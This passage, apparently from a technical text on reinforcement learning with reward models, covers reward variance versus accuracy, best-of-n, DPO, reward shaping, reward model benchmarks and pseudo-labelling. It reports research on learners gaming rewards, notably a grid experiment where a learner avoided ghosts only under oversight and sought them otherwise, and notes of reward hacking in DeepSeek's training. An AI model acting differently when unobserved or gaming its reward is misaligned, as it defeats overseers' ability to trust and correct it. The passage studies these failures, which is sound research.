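Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix the small example above, but it would not help if the reward model spreads its scores widely over replies that the learner almost never produces and gives nearly equal scores to the likely ones. Training with such a model can be arbitrarily slow even if the model has perfect *accuracy*, the share of pairs that it ranks correctly and the usual measure of a reward model's quality. Training can be faster with a very inaccurate model that gives one good reply a far higher score than any other. In the theorem's extreme case, this model may rank every pair without that reply incorrectly, so with 1,000 possible replies its accuracy would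 be 0.2%. The proofs of these comparisons assume exact gradients and a learner with a separate adjustable number for each output, which no real language model has.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. A reward model, ArmoRM, provided the gold reward in place of people. They trained five proxy reward models, varying the share of prompts for which the training pairs came from the learner. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of replies by other models. They also made a version of the gold reward with its scores closer together but in the same order. They put all the scores on a common scale before comparing their variance.

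| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the learner's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the learner's pairs only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback pairs only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

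The learner trained with RLOO, a policy-gradient method in which the baseline for each reply is the average score of the other replies in its group. The squeezed gold reward raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts), one proxy worked better than the gold reward itself. With longer training, the true reward under a proxy levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

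After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the learner's replies, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is not a general rule. They note that the relationship can change with the reward models compared.

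A second experiment used four public reward models to train several learners from the Pythia and Llama families, and the best reward model differed from learner to learner. One reward model's scores had the highest variance for every learner and raised the proxy reward most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. A developer therefore needs to test a reward model on replies from the learner it will train, because a public ranking based on other models' replies can be misleading.

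### Fine-tuning on the best of n

The spread of the scores does not matter if training uses only their order, as in best-of-n fine-tuning. In this method, the learner writes n replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the learner trains on the highest-scoring reply as though a person had written it as an example to follow. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) note in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that Meta used this method for its Llama 2 chat models.

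The probability that a given reply wins has an exact formula. It is the chance that all n draws score no higher than this reply, minus the chance that they all score lower. For four draws in the example:

```
A:  1     − 0.75⁴ = 0.684
B:  0.75⁴ − 0.50⁴ = 0.254
C:  0.50⁴ − 0.25⁴ = 0.059
D:  0.25⁴         = 0.004
```

A learner that imitates the winners perfectly would have these probabilities, with an average score of 1.62 and a divergence of 0.59 nats. The best possible policy at that divergence, which corresponds to a β of about 0.8, averages 1.63, so best-of-n is very close to optimal here. However, best-of-n would produce the same probabilities if A's score were 200.

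Researchers often work out the divergence from n alone:

```
KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n
```

We can derive this by assuming that the learner has so many possible replies that it never writes the same one twice. Let u be a reply's rank by score, scaled from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a reply at rank u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the replies it selects. The average of ln u over those replies is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

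Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula gives an upper bound on the true divergence, and that this bound can be far too high when the learner often repeats itself. In the example, the divergence cannot exceed ln 4, or 1.39 nats, which is the divergence of a learner that always gives A.

| n | Formula, in nats | True divergence in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.33 |
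| 8,192 | 8.01 | 1.39 |

The formula is more accurate for long replies, where exact repeats are rare. It also implies that each additional nat takes roughly 2.7 times as many samples, so the computation needed for best-of-n grows quickly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) used up to 12,500 replies per prompt, or about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many replies for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

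Repeating best-of-n selection over several small rounds takes fewer samples than one large round. If a model perfectly imitates the winners of a best-of-4 round, the best of four of its new replies is equivalent to the best of 16 from the original model. Real models imitate imperfectly, but developers can still use several rounds to move further from the reference policy without drawing thousands of replies at once.

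Best-of-n fine-tuning discards the losing replies, which GRPO uses to make bad outputs less likely. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with a close relative of best-of-n fine-tuning, which trains a model on whichever of its own sampled answers pass a check. On a synthetic counting task, GRPO led by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points on three sets of prompts. Three rounds of the fine-tuning method closed about 30% of the largest gap. The experiments used an exact check of the answers, one 4-billion-parameter model and three runs per method, so the result may not carry over to replies scored by a reward model.

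### Preference training on pairs ranked by the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also works when a reward model makes the comparisons instead of people. The learner generates two or more replies to an unlabelled prompt, and the reward model scores them. DPO then treats the higher-scoring reply in a pair as the preferred one, so the ranking is a pseudo-label. In the example, the pair with the largest score gap is A over D.

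Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the optimum π*. Solving for the score gives

```
r(y) = β ln( π*(y) / ref(y) ) + β ln Z
```

The Bradley–Terry rule uses only the difference between two scores, so the troublesome term β ln Z cancels. Replacing π* with the learner's current policy π gives a loss that a program can compute directly:

```
loss = −ln σ( β ln[ π(preferred)/ref(preferred) ] − β ln[ π(rejected)/ref(rejected) ] )
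```

The learner now acts as the reward model, and its *implicit* score for a reply is β ln(π/ref). Each update makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, more strongly when the implicit scores rank the pair wrongly. At the start every implicit score is 0, so the weight on the pair is σ(0) = 0.5. When the implicit gap between A and D reaches 3, the weight falls to σ(−3) ≈ 0.05.

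The reward model's scores for A and D also differ by 3, which is the implicit gap at the optimal policy. With fixed labels, however, training does not stop there. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, because every copy of the pair has A as the winner. A developer can avoid this by drawing each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, so that A beats D 95% of the time and B 73% of the time. With enough such labels on all six pairs, the minimum of the loss is exactly the policy in the first table. Fixed labels discard the size of each score difference, as best-of-n does, so gaps of 0.01 and 3 produce the same label. The loss also depends only on how the probabilities of the two replies change relative to each other, so it can fall while both replies become less likely.

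*DeepSeekMath* puts all these methods into one formula, in which each multiplies the gradient of a reply's log-probability by a different coefficient. For the first update in the example, ignoring the averaging over replies and tokens, the coefficients are:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gradient with the mean as baseline | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| GRPO | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
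| Fine-tuning on the best of the four | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DPO on A over D, with β = 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO for controlling sentiment, summarising text and dialogue. However, Razin et al., in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that implicit reward models, such as a DPO-trained learner, rely more than explicit ones on superficial cues in the wording, and often generalise worse. This is a reason to keep a separate reward model for ranking replies to unlabelled prompts.

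### Differentiating through the score

A reward model is a neural network, so a program can calculate how its score would change with a small change in its input. If the learner's output also varies smoothly with its weights, as an image's pixels can, the chain rule connects the two:

```
change in score per unit of weight
   = (change in score per unit of output) × (change in output per unit of weight)
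```

Suppose raising one weight by 1 makes an image 2 units brighter, and each unit of brightness adds 0.3 to the score. Raising the weight by 1 then adds about 0.6 to the score. A policy gradient method has to estimate this effect by comparing the scores of brighter and darker images. The direct gradient gives a slope for every pixel of a single image, but computing it requires access to the reward model's internal calculations, not just its final score.

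The four replies in the example are discrete, so the score has no gradient between them. A *relaxation* can get around this by replacing each discrete choice with a weighted blend of the options. DRAKES, a method for designing DNA sequences, uses relaxations to pass the reward model's gradient back to the generator. But a blend of DNA letters is not a real sequence, so a reward model trained only on real sequences may score it unreliably.

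Gromadskii, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDRF*, compared DRAKES with their own policy-gradient method, which does not need the reward model's gradient. They used both to design DNA that is highly active in a line of liver cells. A separate model predicted whether each sequence would be accessible in those cells, which the reward did not measure directly. It predicted that 2.0% of the original generator's sequences would be accessible, compared with 92.3% for DRAKES and 95.3% for the policy-gradient method. The two methods also differed in how they generated sequences and limited drift, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward gradient. It does show that a policy gradient can do well even where a direct gradient is available.

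### What current recipes use

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, describes PPO as the main algorithm behind GPT-4 and Claude, and GRPO as the dominant choice for training reasoning models. Recent open recipes use policy gradients on unlabelled prompts even when human labels are available. *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes its prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, and ignores the human labels during training. The learner writes new replies, and a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scores them, with a penalty for length. *Rufus-Air* uses this method instead of DPO so that the reward acts on the learner's own replies rather than on a fixed set of pairs.

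*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of how language models become sycophantic, also discards the preference labels. The researchers ran GRPO under 41 conditions with 30,823 prompts and eight replies per prompt. GPT-OSS-120B, a general language model with no special training on human comparisons, scored the replies against written criteria.

GRPO is also used for image generators, although their continuous output would allow direct differentiation. *MGPO* (2026) lists several versions for diffusion and flow models, including Flow-GRPO and Dance-GRPO.

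In mathematical reasoning, many developers have kept GRPO but dropped the learned reward model. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses a rule-based check of the answer and also omits the KL penalty. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with rules for accuracy and format instead of a learned reward model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's explanation that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning.

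## Consistent and occasional guidance

DeepSeek dropped the reward model altogether for R1-Zero, but a developer who distrusts a reward model can instead keep it and use it only some of the time. It can score all episodes or a sample, score every step or each output once, and be used throughout training or for one stage. These settings are independent of each other. Standard RLHF scores every reply throughout training, but only once, after its final token. In the Mountain Car experiments of 2010, the approval model scored every action, and its influence faded as training went on.

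### A small push on every choice, or full control of a few

Action biasing and control sharing, the two most successful methods in those experiments, differ in how they distribute guidance across the learner's choices. Action biasing adds w times the approval score to the learner's estimate for every action, while control sharing lets the approval model make the choice alone with probability p.

Suppose the learner estimates a total reward of −100 if the car accelerates left and −104 if it accelerates right, and the approval scores are 0.2 and 0.9. When w is 10, adding w times the approval score gives −98 and −95, so the car accelerates right. When w is 5, the totals are −99 and −99.5, so it accelerates left. Action biasing therefore changes the learner's choice only where its estimates are close together. Control sharing does not use these estimates. If p is 0.5, the car accelerates right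 at least half the time, even if the learner has found that this takes 50 more steps.

Since w and p shrank by 2% after each episode, they fell to half their starting values after 34 episodes (ln 0.5 / ln 0.98 = 34.3) and to 1% after 228. In the example, the learner's own preference prevails over the guidance once w drops below 5.7, which takes 28 episodes. For control sharing, p started at 1 and the probabilities add up to 1 / (1 − 0.98) = 50, so the approval model had control for the equivalent of about 50 of the 500 episodes.

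Action biasing earned significantly more reward over the full run, but the two methods were roughly equal over the last 100 episodes. Knox and Stone took this as a sign that gentle influence works better than all-or-nothing control.

That difference did not hold up in Knox and Stone's 2012 follow-up, which added the pole-balancing task. Neither method was clearly better overall. Because a developer would not know the best strength in advance, Knox and Stone also compared how each method did at its worst strength, how wide a range of strengths helped, and whether the same strength worked on both tasks. Keeping the guidance out of the updates seems to have mattered more than how it was spread over the choices.

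A schedule that fades with the episode number assumes that the person has finished giving feedback before the learner starts. In the second half of the 2012 paper, Knox and Stone let the trainer step in at any time while the learner was also learning from the true reward. The influence of the approval model then had to depend on where the trainer had recently been active:

```
influence = c · ( Σ trace_i · feature_i ) / ( Σ feature_i )
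```

Each feature responds to one region of situations and has a trace between 0 and 1. During feedback, the trace rises at each step by 0.2 times the feature's activity until it reaches 1. Without feedback, it shrinks steadily. If the current situation activates two features at 0.8 and 0.2, and their traces are 1 and 0, the approval model has 80% of its maximum influence c. The guidance can therefore be strong where the trainer has just been correcting the car and weak in the rest of the valley.

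Both methods beat the plain learner on both tasks. Even the weakest result, from control sharing on the pole task with feedback starting after 25 episodes, was almost twice the plain learner's reward. Feedback from the first episode gave the most reward over the whole run, but learners that received feedback later still benefited from their earlier practice. Over equal stretches of training from the moment feedback began, learners with earlier practice did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth. One of the researchers acted as the trainer, and each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance.

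Control sharing makes it hard for a human trainer to give clear feedback. The learner switches abruptly between two policies, so good and bad actions can follow one another within moments.

### Episodes without a score

Semi-supervised reinforcement learning applies the same idea to whole episodes. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* based its description on an informal 2016 essay by Paul Christiano, one of its authors. The essay describes one version of the problem in which randomly chosen episodes receive a reward, and another in which the learner can ask for a reward when it would be most useful.

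The learner can still find out from an unscored episode what its actions lead to. To learn whether the result was good, it needs some estimate of the missing reward. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* gets this estimate from the learner's own successes:

1. The learner trains by ordinary reinforcement learning in the settings where a reward function exists.
2. The algorithm records how the trained learner behaves there and treats the recordings as demonstrations of good behaviour.
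3. The learner acts in the settings without a reward. The algorithm adjusts an estimated reward function to favour the demonstrations over the learner's current behaviour.
4. The learner trains on the estimated reward, and steps 3 and 4 repeat.

Inferring a reward from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it normally requires demonstrations by a human expert. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* reports that, on tasks controlled from camera images, this method gave better results than fitting a reward model directly to the known rewards. A likely reason is that the third step is repeated. If the estimated reward for some new behaviour is too high, the learner moves towards that behaviour, and the next adjustment lowers the estimate. A reward model fitted once to the labelled settings is not corrected in this way.

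A worse problem arises if the learner's input reveals which episodes are overseen. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a five-by-five grid. The learner was supposed to reach a square holding a diamond and avoid one holding a ghost, and reaching either ended the episode. The training program could detect which of the two the learner had reached only if that square was under oversight, and the learner's input showed in advance which squares were.

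In what the researchers called naive training, the learner received −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching any other target. Suppose the ghost is two steps away, the diamond is five steps away, and a reward loses 3% of its value with each step of delay. Without oversight, the ghost is worth 0.97² = 0.94 and the diamond 0.97⁵ = 0.86, so the learner earns more by going to the ghost. With oversight, the ghost is worth −0.94. The trained learner did avoid ghosts under oversight and head for nearby ones otherwise.

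Hiding the oversight markers would only partly have solved this. At 5% oversight, a ghost would give an average reward of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and a diamond would give 1, before any loss from delay. A learner would still choose a ghost over a diamond if the ghost was at least four steps nearer. The underlying fault is the reward of +1 for everything the program could not see.

Cloud and colleagues also tried discarding all episodes that ended without oversight, and the learner never learned the task, however long it trained. An idealised version that had access to every outcome but used an equally small share of the episodes eventually succeeded. This suggests that the learner failed mainly because the discarded episodes were the only ones that could have taught it how to act without oversight, rather than because of the shortage of data.

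Their own method, gradient routing, controls which part of the network learns from which episode. The network had one module for diamonds, one for ghosts and a gate that mixed the two. After an episode that ended under oversight, the update trained the gate to select the module for the target the learner had reached, and left the other module unchanged. Other episodes updated the network as usual. The researchers then used the diamond module on its own. With 5% oversight, it performed about as well as the other two methods did with six times as much oversight, and it still had some success with 1%.

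The paper describes this setting as simplistic and narrow, and the method works only if the remaining module behaves sensibly by itself. The paper also reports performance at the end of training, so naive training might have looked better if it had been stopped earlier. Neither comparison method fitted a reward model to the episodes under oversight and used it to score the rest. On this grid, the reward model would only have had to tell a diamond from a ghost, and the developers could have left the oversight markers out of its input. The learner would then have had no unscored episodes to exploit, although it could still have exploited the reward model's mistakes.

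A reward model can also score only the cases in which it is confident. *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Huang and Sun, 2025) applies this approach to video games and robot tasks where almost every step earns a reward of zero. Its estimator compares an unrewarded step with the rare rewarded ones and assigns a probability to each reward value seen so far. To do this, it averages the predictions of two networks, one using the situation and the action, the other using the situation that follows. If the networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 to a reward of 1, the confidence is 0.8. The learner then receives the estimated reward if the confidence threshold is 0.75, but nothing if it is 0.85.

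The estimator also trains on the unrewarded steps. The program makes a slightly distorted and a heavily distorted version of each situation, and training pushes the estimator's predictions for the two to agree where it is confident about both. In the environments with the rarest rewards, Li and colleagues report peak scores up to twice those of methods that learn only from the rewarded steps. Several of their graphs show the best score reached so far, so they would not reveal a later collapse in performance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that adding rewards in this way risks reward hacking.

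### One score per output, or one per step

A single score at the end of a long reply gives little information about which part earned it. Scores along the way would help, but they can change which behaviour gets the highest total. Suppose a robot must pass through a doorway to reach its charger, and a developer adds a bonus of 1 every time it enters the doorway. The robot can collect bonuses indefinitely by stepping in and out.

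Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found in 1999 which bonuses avoid this problem. As Knox and Stone explain, a fixed bonus is guaranteed to leave the set of best policies unchanged only if it is the difference between two values of a *potential*, a number attached to each situation. With rewards that lose value over time, the rule is:

```
bonus for moving from s to s′  =  γ · φ(s′) − φ(s)
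```

Here φ is the potential, which can be any function of the situation, and γ is the discount factor, the fraction of a reward's value that remains after each step of delay. Let φ be 0 in the room and 1 in the doorway, with γ = 0.9. Entering the doorway earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Stepping back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which counts as −0.9 because it comes a step later, so the round trip earns nothing in total. If the developer left γ out of the formula, the robot would gain 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 from every round trip.

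The same cancellation happens over a whole episode:

```
Σ γᵗ · [ γ · φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ) ]  =  −φ(s₀)        if φ is 0 once the episode has ended
```

Every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the first remains in the total. It depends only on where the episode began, so it is the same for all policies and cannot change their ranking.

The theorem covers only fixed bonuses. Knox and Stone avoided its restriction in their reward-bonus method by letting the bonus fade. Their potential-based bonus had little effect, and they suspect this is because people's feedback mostly indicated which action was better in a given situation rather than which situations were better to be in. The estimated rewards of Li and colleagues are not differences of potentials, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to them.

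For a language model, a natural potential is the score of the reply so far. An ordinary reward model cannot supply it, because its training uses only the output at the last token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, published by Meta in April 2026, measured this by asking reward models to pick the better of two replies from the first half of each. The paper then introduces temporally coherent reward modelling, which adds two penalties to the usual Bradley–Terry loss:

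```
extra loss = 0.01 · Σ ( score at token k − score at last token )²
           + 0.1  · Σ ( score at token k − score at token k+1 )²
```

Training treats the later score in each bracket as fixed, so only the earlier score is updated. Squared error is smallest at the average, so the score at each token becomes a forecast of the final score. If 60% of the replies that begin a certain way end with a score of 2 and the other 40% with −1, the best score for that beginning is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8.

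| Underlying model | First half only, ordinary | First half only, coherent | Whole reply, ordinary | Whole reply, coherent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

The penalties have to be weak. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B that used only the first penalty, raising its weight from 0.01 to 1 cut accuracy on whole replies from 92.7% to 72.8%.

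In one example, a reply listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but put 10 where 8 belonged. The coherent model's score fell sharply at the mistake and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed, while the ordinary model's score fluctuated throughout.

Subtracting each score from the next gives a separate reward for every token. Suppose a reply has four parts, and the scores after each part are 0.5, 1.2, −0.3 and 0.4. If an empty reply scores 0, the rewards are 0.5, 0.7, −1.5 and 0.7. They add up to the final score of 0.4, so by the argument above they do not change which policy is best, but they give the learner much more precise feedback. With only the final score, a simple policy gradient credits all four parts with 0.4. With the separate rewards, it credits each part with the sum of the rewards from that part on, so the mistaken third part gets −1.5 + 0.7 = −0.8.

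That −0.8 is also the final score minus the score just before the third part, 0.4 − 1.2. The score so far therefore acts as a baseline, as the value model does in PPO. If the reward at every token were instead the score itself, a reply with a steady score of 0.5 would receive a total of 25 over 50 tokens and 100 over 200, which would encourage the learner to ramble.

In its PPO experiments, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* still takes the reward from the last token only and leaves token-by-token rewards to future work. It uses the reward model's scores at earlier tokens in place of a separate value model. When the frozen coherent reward model served as both reward model and value model, peak memory use fell by 27% and the time per step by 19%, while the learner's scores stayed about the same. An ordinary value model took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, whereas this one was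 accurate from the start. The comparison of replies used a different set-up from the one that produced these savings, with a small trainable addition to the frozen model. A language model acting as judge preferred the new learner's replies in 33.7% of comparisons and the ordinary learner's in 34.3%.

The forecasts are approximate and depend on the rest of the reply resembling the training data, but the learner may finish the same beginning differently as it changes. Labels for individual steps also remain more informative. On ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions, the coherent model scored 44.9, the best among models trained only on final outcomes, while a much larger model trained on step labels scored 78.3.

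### Bringing the score in late, or fading it out

DeepSeek used learned preference rewards for only part of R1's training. According to its paper on the model, the second stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and used rule-based rewards for reasoning problems. DeepSeek added general prompts and preference rewards only for the last 400 steps, because it had found that more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking.

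This is the reverse of the order in Mountain Car, where the learned score was strongest at the beginning and the true reward then had hundreds of episodes to correct any bad habits learned from the approval model. In R1's training, the preference rewards came last, so no later training could correct such habits. The rule-based checks continued alongside the preference rewards, but they did not measure whether replies to general questions were helpful. For those prompts, the safeguard was to use the preference rewards only briefly.

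Fading a score out is useful only if the learner still has a trustworthy signal to learn from. Knox and Stone describe the two signals in Mountain Car as complementary. The true reward is correct by definition but contains little information at each step, while human approval is informative but fallible. The learner could use approval to get started and then rely on the true reward.

Suppose instead that a developer trains a chat assistant only on a reward model's scores, multiplying them by a weight that shrinks from 1 to 0 while keeping the KL penalty. In the earlier example with four replies and β = 1, the optimal probability of the best reply, A, is 0.64 at full weight, 0.46 at half weight and 0.25 at zero, where it began. Fading the scores would therefore pull the learner back to the reference policy and undo what it had learned. Without the KL penalty, the learner would stop changing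 once the weight reached zero, so fading would only end training gradually. In GRPO, the shrinking weight would not even reduce the learner's advantages before then, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it.

Recipes that learn only from a reward model, such as *Rufus-Air*, therefore use its score throughout training, unless people supply new labels along the way. The grid with the ghost shows what can happen when the remaining signal is bad. Wherever oversight was missing, the learner was still rewarded with +1 for reaching the ghost.

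## How reliable the scores are where no human has labelled

A reward model can score every episode, but some scores are more reliable than others. They are most reliable on new prompts of a familiar kind, such as another request to summarise an article. They are more likely to be wrong on harder or different tasks, for example when a reward model trained on school algebra scores olympiad solutions. Scores can also become less reliable as the learner trains, because it starts to write replies unlike any that people compared, even on familiar prompts.

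Developers usually test a reward model by holding back some of the human comparisons from training and checking how many it predicts correctly. The held-back prompts come from the same pool as the training prompts, and the same models wrote the replies, so the test mainly measures accuracy on new prompts of a familiar kind. For example, the reward model that Razin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback was much less accurate on the learner's replies than on UltraFeedback replies, partly because the learner's replies were harder to rank.

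### What current benchmarks test

Public benchmarks cover a wider range of tasks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, with replies from 20 language models and some human writers. About 70% of the prompts were unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Older benchmarks mostly reused prompts from tests that developers also run on the finished learner.

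Most prompts have one good reply and three bad ones, and the reward model has to give the good one the highest score. This is harder than choosing between two replies. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time instead of 50%, and a reward model that ranks each pair correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would score the good reply above all three bad ones only 51% of the time (0.8³).

The prompts fall into six areas. For factuality, the researchers told some models to insert subtle errors, and kept a reply only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, a program checks each reply. The other areas are mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. For example, if the task is to name a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong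 one without strongly preferring red to green.

An older benchmark, RM-Bench, tests whether style can mislead a reward model. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), the replies differ subtly in content and also vary in length and formatting. In the hard setting, the better reply is plain and the worse one is longer or more elaborately formatted. Each comparison has two replies, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

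The table compares three reward models from the open Skywork series. The RewardBench 2 scores come from Malik and colleagues, and the RM-Bench scores come from *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

| Test | V2, Llama 3.1, 8B | V2, Qwen3, 8B | v0.2, Gemma 2, 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench 2, average | 84.1 | 78.4 | 75.3 |
| Factuality | 84.6 | 79.9 | 76.7 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 50.0 | 37.5 |
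| Mathematics | 77.6 | 77.0 | 67.2 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 94.0 | 96.9 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 96.4 | 91.7 |
| Several right answers | 81.2 | 72.9 | 81.8 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 97.0 | 91.9 | 88.9 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 86.5 | 70.1 | 42.1 |

The Gemma-based model did worse than guessing on the hard pairs, so style often outweighed correctness in its scores. The newer models do much better on these pairs, and a version of the Llama-based one trained with a set of 40 million preference pairs reached 93.5%. All three still have difficulty with precise instructions. On JudgeBench, whose 620 pairs test factual and logical correctness, *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 80.0 for the Llama-based V2 model and 73.4 for the Qwen-based one.

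### How well benchmark scores predict training results

Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 replies from one learner, on seven tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the test scores of the replies they picked.

Training results were harder to predict from benchmark scores. The researchers ran PPO on one learner, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 reward models. The learner averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought it to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved on the same preference data. Very low benchmark scores did predict poor results, but among reward models that scored above that, a higher score made little difference.

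The one large exception was that the learner did much worse when the reward model came from a different branch of its family or had trained on different prompts, even with some of the highest-scoring reward models. The mismatched reward models came from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3, so sharing a base model was not enough. The contrast with best-of-16 probably arises because best-of-16 only selects from replies the learner already writes, while PPO moves the learner towards new ones. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own learner's family instead of downloading the reward model itself.

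Other studies also find weak links between benchmark scores and downstream results, though most of these studies are small. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models of the time, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results for its own benchmark, and lower correlations for two rival benchmarks. These values are all consistent with a comparison of six reward models, which is too few to tell the benchmarks apart. *PRMB* (2026), on counselling conversations, found a correlation of 0.700 between its own ranking and best-of-n results, against 0.633 for RewardBench 2. Its significance levels imply that it compared nine reward models, which is also too few for that difference to mean much.

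*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a reply. On HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, their accuracy correlated at 0.37 with the learner's results after RLHF. When a choice counted as correct only if the reasons were also sound, the correlation was 0.95. The accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, too narrow a range to predict much, but the second measure did separate these models. A reward model that picks the right reply for a bad reason may well pick the wrong one when the replies change.

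### Labelling its own training data

A reward model can also help to extend its own training set. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, used this procedure:

1. Train a reward model on a small set of human comparisons.
2. Use it to predict the better reply in each unlabelled pair. The prediction is the pseudo-label.
3. Keep the pairs in which the model gives its prediction a probability of at least 0.8.
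4. Train again on the human labels and these pseudo-labels together, then return to step 2.

Their reward models read both replies at once and gave the probability that one was better. They trained two language models on part of a collection of about 700,000 comparisons and hid the remaining labels. A third model, PairRM, was already a reward model, so they trained it further on pseudo-labels alone. The scores below are averages on the first RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%.

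| Model | Human labels used | Before pseudo-labels | After three rounds | With all the human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43,750 | 68.8 | 84.2 | 86.2 |
| PairRM, 0.4B | None | 58.0 | 70.1 | Not tested |

The Llama model came within about two points of full supervision using a sixteenth of the labels. He et al. also used the self-trained Gemma reward model to label pairs for one round of DPO on an untuned Gemma-2B, which then scored 2.29 on MT-Bench, a chat test graded by GPT-4. It scored 1.76 when the pairs were labelled by the reward model from before self-training, and 1.41 without DPO. All three scores are poor on a ten-point scale.

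For the Gemma and Llama models, the unlabelled pairs came from the same datasets as the labelled ones. The experiment therefore shows that pseudo-labels can replace human labels on familiar kinds of prompt, but it is much weaker evidence that they can do so on new tasks.

The averages also don't show how much results differed between models on Chat Hard, the RewardBench category with the trickier chat pairs. Llama's accuracy there rose from 41% to 59% during self-training. Gemma's had dropped from 50% to 36% while it learned from human labels, and was still 36% after three rounds of pseudo-labels. PairRM's fell from 53% to 43%. He et al. explain that the ordinary chat pairs favour long replies and the hard ones favour simple replies, and that a small model struggles to learn both.

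A length preference like this can grow through self-training. Suppose people label 100 pairs and prefer the longer reply in 85 of them, and the reward model learns only length. It then gives the longer reply a probability of 0.85 in every new pair, which is above the threshold. On 1,000 unlabelled pairs with the same pattern, it labels the longer reply as better every time and is wrong in 150. The longer reply now wins in 1,085 of the 1,100 training pairs, so retraining raises the probability the model gives it from 85% to 98.6%. The threshold removes only uncertain labels, so these confident errors stay in the training set.

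In their Gemma experiment, He and colleagues found that the model's probabilities matched the true labels better after self-training, so this kind of runaway error was not dominant there. They acknowledge that a weak initial model could pass its mistakes on to later rounds, but think the threshold greatly reduces the risk.

Later methods try to stop this. *PerSPL* (2026) adjusts the reward model's confidence using only the human-labelled examples, and restarts the model from random weights before each round. In the length example, this adjustment would keep the confidence at 85%, because the 15 exceptions among the human labels would still count in full, but the wrong labels would still pass a threshold of 0.8. *LEASE* (2024) also requires low uncertainty before it keeps a pseudo-label, which reduces errors but may leave a narrower range of examples. *ConsistRM* (2026) combines the current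 prediction with those from earlier rounds. That should help with predictions that fluctuate, but not with a steady preference for length, because those predictions would agree from round to round.

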